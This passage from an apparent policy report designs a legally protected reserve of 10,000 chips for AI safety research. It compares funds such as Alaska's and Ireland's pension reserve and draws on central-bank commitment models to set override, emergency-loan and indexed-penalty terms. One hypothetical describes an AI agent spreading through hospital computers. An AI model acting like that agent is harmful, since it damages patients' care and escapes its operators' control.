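| Nuclear Waste Fund | US Treasury | Federal accounts | Utilities and state regulators, through the courts | Millions of electricity customers, few of whom follow it | $51.4 billion left largely unspent |
| Reactor dismantling trusts | Outside trustees | United States | NRC | People near each plant, and customers who paid | $95.5 billion in place; $266,000 of misuse found |
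| Chad's oil revenue | Escrow agent, then the government | London, then Chad | World Bank | Most of the population, in principle | Parliament relaxed the law within three years of the first oil; Bank withdrew in 2008 |
| Argentina's pension accounts | Private companies | Mostly Argentina | Savers, through the courts | About 9.5 million account holders | State took about $30 billion |
| Ireland's pension reserve | State commission | Investments worldwide | Nobody outside the state | Future pensioners | €20.7 billion went into two banks |
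| Alaska, principal | State corporation | Investments worldwide | Courts, and voters who must approve any amendment | Residents, including future ones | Unspent |
| Alaska, earnings | State corporation | Investments worldwide | Nobody who can compel the full dividend | More than 600,000 dividend recipients | State has paid less than the formula since 2016 |

Holding the money abroad did little to protect any of these funds. Keeping Chad's money in London did not help the country's poor once the money was sent home, and Ireland's foreign shares were easy to sell. Who held the money mattered more, but only against some threats. A separate trustee kept reactor operators from taking the money set aside for dismantling, but Argentina's separate managers could not protect the money they held from an act of Congress.

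### Whether people would notice the loss

One explanation for Alaska's success is that a fund lasts when many people would notice its loss. A politician who takes money from a fund can spend it, but loses the support of anyone who minds. Ireland's fund was not due to pay anything out until 2025, so few voters were likely to mind when money was taken from it in 2009. Alaskan households get a cheque each autumn and can tell when it shrinks.

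In 1999, Alaska held an advisory vote on using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, and about 83 percent voted no. The vote had no legal force, but governors and legislators left the dividend formula alone for the next 17 years. The law does not easily explain their restraint, because the 2017 ruling suggests that they could have cut the dividend at any time.

Argentina's government took the pension accounts of nine and a half million people even though each account was in its owner's name. In exchange, the state promised them pensions. A worker of forty lost a balance that had recently been falling and was promised a state pension in 25 years, so it was difficult to say who was worse off and by how much. A government that wanted to take a compute reserve could likewise offer researchers "equivalent access" to a future public machine, and many might accept.

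The 2016 dividend cut also shows that a large constituency can delay a raid for years but protects the money much less reliably once it is badly needed elsewhere. Alaskans noticed the cut, and Mike Dunleavy, who succeeded Walker as governor, had campaigned on restoring the full amount. The legislature still refused to pay it because that would have required deep cuts to services or a new tax, which people would also have noticed.

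Public money doesn't always need a constituency to protect it, either. Few people know how much is in the trust for dismantling their local reactor. The money has stayed in place largely because a regulator checks the balance on the public's behalf and the operators cannot outvote the regulator.

A reserve of 10,000 chips for a few hundred safety researchers would have a very small constituency. One way to enlarge it would be to set aside a tenth of the reserve, 8.76 million chip-hours a year, for 5,000 students and academics across the country. Each would get 1,752 hours, enough to run one chip for 73 days. Universities in many districts would hear about a seizure at once from students and academics who vote.

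Giving five thousand academics a tenth of the compute has a drawback beyond the loss of that tenth. Alaskans defend their dividend at least as fiercely as they defend saving for their grandchildren, though a larger dividend can leave less to invest. The academics might similarly defend their own hours and care little whether the rest of the compute still went to AI safety. The terms would have to protect the main purpose separately, or the developer could avoid the academics' opposition by leaving their share alone.

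### How far the comparison goes

This evidence is thin. It covers fewer than six countries or states, since two of the funds are American federal arrangements for the same industry. People also write more about funds that get into trouble. A reserve that paid for harbour repairs for fifty years without dispute would attract few lawsuits and little interest from historians, so a partner cannot use these cases to estimate how often governments break such promises.

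These cases are more useful for disproving general claims than for confirming them. Argentina's experience refutes the claim that private ownership always protects a fund, and Chad's refutes the same claim about offshore escrow. No single case can establish that a safeguard works, because the safeguards were used in combination. Alaska's principal had a constitutional clause, a popular dividend and a separate reserve of spendable earnings, and we cannot know how it would have fared over the last fifty years without one of them.

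Compute also loses value much faster than money. The Nuclear Waste Fund has failed at its purpose for decades but still has $51.4 billion that could pay for a repository, and Ireland got most of its money back. Chips left idle for decades would be scrap. A delayed start was the mildest thing that happened to any of these funds, but a legislature that delayed the start of a compute reserve could destroy most of its value.

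The other difference is that taking money leaves a smaller balance. Inspectors caught a $57,000 misuse at Palisades because they could trace the payment. If a developer ran its own product on reserved chips overnight, all 10,000 would still be there in the morning, and an auditor who only counted them would find nothing wrong.

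## Amendments, emergency exits and a complete worked design

Ireland may have been right to spend its pension reserve on rescuing its banks. Rules that stop a developer or a government from taking reserved chips can also stop it when it has a good reason to take them.

### When keeping the promise does harm

Research purposes go out of date. Suppose the deed reserves the 10,000 chips for research on one kind of AI model, and developers abandon that kind of model in the third year. The trustee would have to devote 87.6 million chip-hours a year to systems nobody uses, or ask a court to change the purpose. The Barnes Foundation waited 27 months for permission to move its gallery. Over the same period, the reserve would use 197 million chip-hours, worth $493 million at $2.50 an hour.

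The holder can also fall under the influence of a group with its own interests. Trustees who choose their own successors might gradually fill the board with people from two or three laboratories and give those laboratories most of the compute hours. The rules that protect honest trustees from the developer would also make it harder for anyone else to intervene.

The most urgent case is an incident that the reserved chips could help to contain. Suppose an AI agent is spreading through hospital computers, and defenders need thousands of chips to run models that look for weaknesses in the hospitals' software before the agent finds them. Even with enough money, the defenders may not be able to get other chips in time. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. If the deed limits the chips to "safety research only", the trustee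 would have to turn the defenders away or break the deed.

Rigidity also discourages people from making promises. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) describes the consequences of breaking a promise to hold a currency at a fixed rate as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments. A developer that could never recover its chips might reserve 1,000 instead of 10,000. It might also put off an irrevocable commitment, since it can always make one next year.

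### A guardian who is stricter than the promisor

Economists have studied this trade-off mainly in central banks. A government wants low inflation but is tempted to create unexpected inflation, which temporarily raises employment. Workers and firms foresee this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, shows that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. A simplified textbook version makes both the gain and the cost easy to calculate. The banker tries to minimise

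π² + b(y − k)²

Here π is inflation, y is how far output is above its normal level, k is how far above normal the banker wants it, and b is the weight the banker puts on output. Unexpected inflation raises output one for one, and a shock of size u, such as a jump in the oil price, lowers it. If people correctly predict how the banker behaves, average inflation is b × k, and output falls by u / (1 + b) after a shock.

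Suppose k is 4 percent and society's b is 1. A banker who shares society's priorities produces average inflation of 4 percent. A stricter banker with a b of 0.25 produces only 1 percent, and average output is no lower because people expect the lower inflation. But if a shock would cut output by 5 percent without any response from the bank, the first banker limits the fall to 2.5 percent, while the stricter one lets it reach 4 percent. Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

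The trustees of a compute reserve should similarly value the research more than the developer does. Trustees who shared the developer's priorities would have the same incentive to break the commitment once the partner had paid, and placing extra weight on research offsets that incentive.

The extra weight does harm in an emergency. Suppose a year of research is worth $300 million and the trustees treat it as worth $900 million. They would refuse to give up the chips for a year of commercial use worth $438 million, which reassures the partner. But they would also refuse to give them to defenders who could prevent $800 million of damage, leaving society $500 million worse off. Trustees who put infinite weight on research would refuse however large the damage was.

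### An override with a price

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model keeps the strict central banker but adds an exit. The government may dismiss or override the banker but suffers political damage if it does, as Lohmann later explained in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003). After a small shock, the damage would outweigh the benefit of an override, so the banker can ignore the government. After a large shock, the benefit would outweigh the damage, so the banker gives way just enough that the government has no reason to act. The government therefore never suffers the damage.

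An example with invented figures shows why this can beat both full discretion and no exit. In an ordinary year the research is worth $300 million and the chips could earn $219 million elsewhere. In an emergency year the chips could prevent $3 billion of damage. Overriding the trustees costs the promisor $500 million in disruption and lost reputation, a loss that benefits nobody.

| Rule | Ordinary year | Emergency year | Yearly average if 1 year in 100 is an emergency | Yearly average if 1 year in 20 is |
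|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | $219 million | $3,000 million | $247 million | $358 million |
| No exit | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Override costing $500 million | $300 million | $2,500 million | $322 million | $410 million |

Under full discretion the partner stays out, because the promisor would take the chips every year. A reserve with no exit does better than full discretion only if emergencies come less than about once in 34 years. The costly override does better than either rule in the last two columns. With the override, the partner would still join if one year in 20 were an emergency, though its expected gain would fall from $50 million a year to $35 million.

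The override has to cost more than $219 million, or the promisor would use it every year, and less than $3 billion, or the promisor would never use it. If the price of compute doubled, the lower limit would rise to $438 million, so the cost of an override should rise with the price of compute.

Trustees can often avoid an override by lending the promisor chips first. If the benefit is proportional to the number of chips, the promisor would be as well off borrowing about 8,300 chips for free as taking all 10,000 at a cost of $500 million. The trustees could lend that many and keep 1,700 for the researchers.

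Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that governments can achieve this in practice. Lohmann's strongest results require a government that can choose both the banker's preferences and the exact penalty for an override. The public must also believe that the government will leave the bank alone in normal times. Real override clauses are vague. For example, the British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", and people will disagree about which circumstances are extreme. A promisor that could decide this for itself would again have almost full discretion.

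The cost of an override also depends on who judges it. Lohmann argues that voters can punish a government severely but can distinguish only a few simple situations, whereas specialists can tell a justified exception from a broken promise. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a money supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it, but it explained its misses to specialists and its reputation did not suffer. Researchers and auditors could judge an emergency loan of chips in the same way if they saw the usage records and the borrower's reasons. But there are few of them, so their disapproval alone is unlikely to cost a promisor $500 million, and the contract has to impose most of that cost.

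Some evidence of an emergency may be secret, such as details of a weakness that attackers have not yet found. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public does not. The paper's solution is to cap inflation and let the bank choose freely below the cap. The cap should be tighter when the bank is more tempted to cheat. A reserve could likewise limit how many chips the trustees may lend on evidence they cannot publish.

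### Five ways out

Different exit rules deal with different reasons for breaking a promise.

| Exit rule | Cause of breach it answers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The purpose has become obsolete | The promisor has little future cooperation to lose near the end |
| Delay before an amendment | A sudden temptation, such as a rival's new model | Too slow for an incident |
| Supermajority | New leaders with only narrow support | A minority can block a needed change |
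| Consent of an outside body | The promisor and the holder collude, or somebody captures the holder | The outside body may be slow or captured too |
| Override with automatic replacement | A true emergency | The promisor may be unable to replace what it took |

None of these rules deals with insolvency, where the outcome depends mainly on who owns the chips.

A 90-day delay would let researchers use another 21.6 million chip-hours before an amendment took effect and give the enforcer time to go to court. Some of the panic that follows a competitor's product launch would also subside in that time.

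Germany's experience suggests that requiring outside consent can slow legal changes without blocking them. Changes to the Bundesbank's governing law needed the agreement of the upper house of parliament, which the state governments controlled. The federal government reorganised the central banking system in 1957 and 1992 and got roughly what it wanted, but only after delays and political damage. Lohmann notes that neither change disrupted the economy, whereas countries suffered badly when the gold standard broke down.

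She explains the difference with the German engineering term *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to fail first so that the rest of the machine survives. A reserve could set aside half its chips for emergency loans, so that nobody would have to dissolve the trust or interrupt all the research during an incident.

The emergency clause also needs a time limit that the borrower cannot avoid by redefining a term. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes an American law under which a president who uses limited force without prior authorisation from Congress must report within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. In 2011 the government argued that the 60-day limit did not apply to its air strikes in Libya because they were not "hostilities". The time limit on a loan of chips should therefore start when someone other than the researchers first uses the chips, whatever the borrower calls that use.

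Automatic replacement discourages false claims. Suppose a borrower must return 1.5 chip-hours for every one it takes. If it borrows 5,000 chips for 14 days, it uses 1.68 million chip-hours and owes 2.52 million. Returning them over the next 90 days would take about 1,170 extra chips. People defending a hospital would accept these terms, but a product team would accept only if a chip-hour now were worth more than 1.5 later. The borrower should return chip-hours rather than cash, because researchers may be unable to buy computing time during a shortage.

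### The complete design

The table lists terms for the 10,000-chip reserve. The thresholds and administrative costs are invented, and the equipment costs are the ones used earlier for the trust.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Title | A charitable trust owns 6,000 chips at home, and a sister trust under foreign law owns 4,000 abroad |
| Sites and operators | Two data centres with different operators, neither connected to the developer |
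| Operating fund | $521 million at the start: $498 million to run the chips and replace them once, and $23 million for trustees, auditor and enforcer |
| Trustees | Five, with staggered three-year terms, each chosen by a different body |
| Enforcer | A law office chosen by the research partner; the attorney general can also sue |
| Metering | Operators send hourly records to an independent auditor, who inspects a sample of jobs and certifies at least 20 million research hours a quarter |
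| Collateral | The developer deposits 1.5 times a year's market rent with an escrow agent, or $329 million at first, and tops it up monthly |
| Government contract | If a new law or order takes the chips, the government owes 1.5 times the market value of the lost hours |
| Amendment | Three trustees can update the research topics after 30 days; other changes need four trustees, the enforcer's consent and 90 days |
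| Emergency | Three trustees can lend up to 5,000 chips for 14 days and four can lend more or for longer; the borrower returns 1.5 hours for each hour used |
| Expiry | Five years; the escrow agent returns the deposit six months later if the final audit finds no breach |

The developer, the partner, a national academy of sciences, the universities that use the reserve and a research council in the foreign host country each choose one trustee, so none of them controls the three votes needed for an emergency loan. The same five trustees direct both trusts in normal times, but the foreign trustee company must ignore any instructions they give under a government order. To limit capture, no laboratory may receive more than a fifth of the hours, and the enforcer can ask a court to remove a trustee who breaks this rule.

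Staggered terms may also keep the trustees firm. Mihov and Sibert model a committee of two central bankers whose terms overlap. Some bankers always vote for zero inflation. Others are tempted to inflate but may vote for zero inflation at first to gain a reputation for toughness, which they give up only when a shock is large enough. The committee therefore tends to keep inflation low in normal times but still respond to large shocks, without any government override. In models with a single policymaker who may be tempted, inflation tends to be low early in the term and high at the end. Staggering prevents all five trustees from reaching their final year together, though the reserve itself will still end.

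Splitting the chips between two countries limits researchers' largest jobs to 6,000 chips, because they cannot easily use both sites as one machine. To enter the arrangement, the developer has to provide $300 million of chips, the $521 million fund and the $329 million deposit, or about $1.15 billion in total. It gets the deposit back if it keeps its promise, but many developers would probably still refuse. A reserve of 1,000 chips on the same terms would cost roughly a tenth as much.

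### When a fixed penalty stops working

The developer keeps its promise if the gain from breaking it, G, is no more than p × L + dV, where p × L is the expected penalty and dV is the value of future cooperation. Suppose the price of compute starts at $2.50 per chip-hour and rises 20 percent a year. Within a year it passes $2.85, and the partner's contribution of $250 million a year no longer makes up for the chips' commercial value. The safest assumption is therefore that dV is zero.

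As before, p is 0.8. The table assumes the worst case, in which the developer regains control of all the chips for a year. It compares a fixed penalty of $300 million with a penalty of 1.5 times the market value of the hours taken.

| Year | Price at start of year | Gain from a year's use | Expected fixed penalty | Expected indexed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $219 million | $240 million: keeps | $263 million: keeps |
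| 2 | $3.00 | $263 million | $240 million: breaks | $315 million: keeps |
| 3 | $3.60 | $315 million | $240 million: breaks | $378 million: keeps |
| 4 | $4.32 | $378 million | $240 million: breaks | $454 million: keeps |
| 5 | $5.18 | $454 million | $240 million: breaks | $545 million: keeps |

If the price climbs steadily, it passes the fixed penalty's limit of $2.74 after about six months. A fixed penalty of $568 million would have been just enough for all five years. But nobody knows the price in advance, and if it rose 40 percent a year, even this larger penalty would be too small by the fourth year.

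The indexed penalty works at any market price as long as p is at least two thirds. It also works in the developer's last year, because it does not rely on future cooperation. But the deposit behind it has to rise with the market price. If the price rises 20 percent between two payments, the deposit falls from 1.5 to 1.25 times the gain, and the developer no longer loses by breaking its promise. SemiAnalysis reported that one-year H100 rents rose 15 to 20 percent in about a month in early 2026, so the developer should top up the deposit monthly. A missed payment should count as a breach.

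With p at 0.8, the indexed penalty still fails to deter a developer that values the chips at more than 1.2 times the market price, as one easily could in a shortage. SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's short-term market in early 2026. The penalty would also fail to deter the developer in the earlier example, which expected $719 million from a year's use because it hoped to gain a commanding lead. Only the trust's physical and legal control of the chips can stop such a developer.

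The choice of index matters as much as the multiplier. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı 2026) groups posted prices by chip generation. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 an hour to $5.45, while the median for the oldest fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the change may come from the mix of listings, which varies from month to month. If the trust installed new chips but the penalty was still based on the oldest group's price, the developer could gain $5.45 an hour for an expected penalty of only $1.27. The penalty should therefore use the price for the generation of chips the trust holds.

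Publishers of these indexes often have a stake in the market. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes for three Nvidia chips that combine prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. SemiAnalysis also helps AI companies find chips to rent. The trading firm DRW backs another publisher, Silicon Data, according to the American exchange operator CME Group (2026). The deed could use the median of three indexes, so that no single publisher could move the penalty far. It should also name substitutes in case an index closes. Al Bayan reports that early attempts to trade internet bandwidth, from 1999, struggled to find a common standard and collapsed along with their backer, Enron.

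Futures might eventually make the deposit adjust automatically to chip rents. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes planned cash-settled contracts that each cover 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. The escrow agent could hold 180,000 of them, enough to cover 10,000 chips for 1.5 years, and they would gain value as rents rose. The contracts would extend only 36 months ahead, so the agent would have to buy new ones during a five-year reserve. Sachwert Magazin reports that they missed their planned launch on 5 October 2026, when the American regulator extended its review to 9 November.

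### Four attempts to undo the reserve

The reserve would survive a new chief executive who wanted the chips for a product. The company's engineers cannot reassign them, because the operators take instructions only from the trustees. To borrow them by claiming an emergency, the chief executive would need three trustees to agree, and the company would then owe 1.5 hours for every hour borrowed. The company could try to buy one of the operators, so the trustees need the right to move the chips at the company's expense if it does. If the company stopped topping up the deposit, it would forfeit hundreds of millions of dollars and still not have the chips. The chief executive could offer the trustees newer hardware in return for half the hours, but four trustees and the enforcer would have to accept, and the researchers would have 90 days to object.

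The arrangement also survives the developer's insolvency, provided that the developer was solvent when it set up the trusts and received fair value for the chips. The developer's creditors have no claim on the chips or the operating fund. They get only the developer's right to recover the deposit if nobody breaks the promise. The monthly top-ups would probably stop, and a bankruptcy court might delay the trust in collecting a forfeited deposit, so the penalty would be a much weaker deterrent. But the research would continue because the trusts already have the money to run the chips. If the developer became insolvent while it still owed hours from an emergency loan, the trustees could ask for the value of those hours from the deposit.

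A new government might want to end a programme associated with its opponents. Repealing the law that supported the reserve would not give it the chips, because the trusts own them. If it took them at the start of the third year, its contract would require it to pay about $1.4 billion for the remaining three years at that year's price. The reserve would therefore probably survive a government that wanted to save money or make a political point. It would not survive a legislature determined enough to pay, or to change the law on payment and fight the trustees in court for years. The government might also be more tempted by the cash in the operating fund than by the chips, as Argentina's was by pension savings.

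The design does not protect the reserve from a wartime order at home. The domestic operator would have to put military work first, whatever the trustees said. Over a year, the researchers would lose the use of 6,000 chips, or 52.6 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the contract would entitle the trust to $197 million, which is too little to deter a government that expects $1 billion of military benefit. The deposit gives no protection either, because the developer should not forfeit it for an order it did not seek.

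The 4,000 chips abroad might keep supplying 35 million chip-hours a year. But the home government could forbid its own citizens to use them or press the host country to shut them down. If the host were an ally in the same war, it might take them for its own forces.
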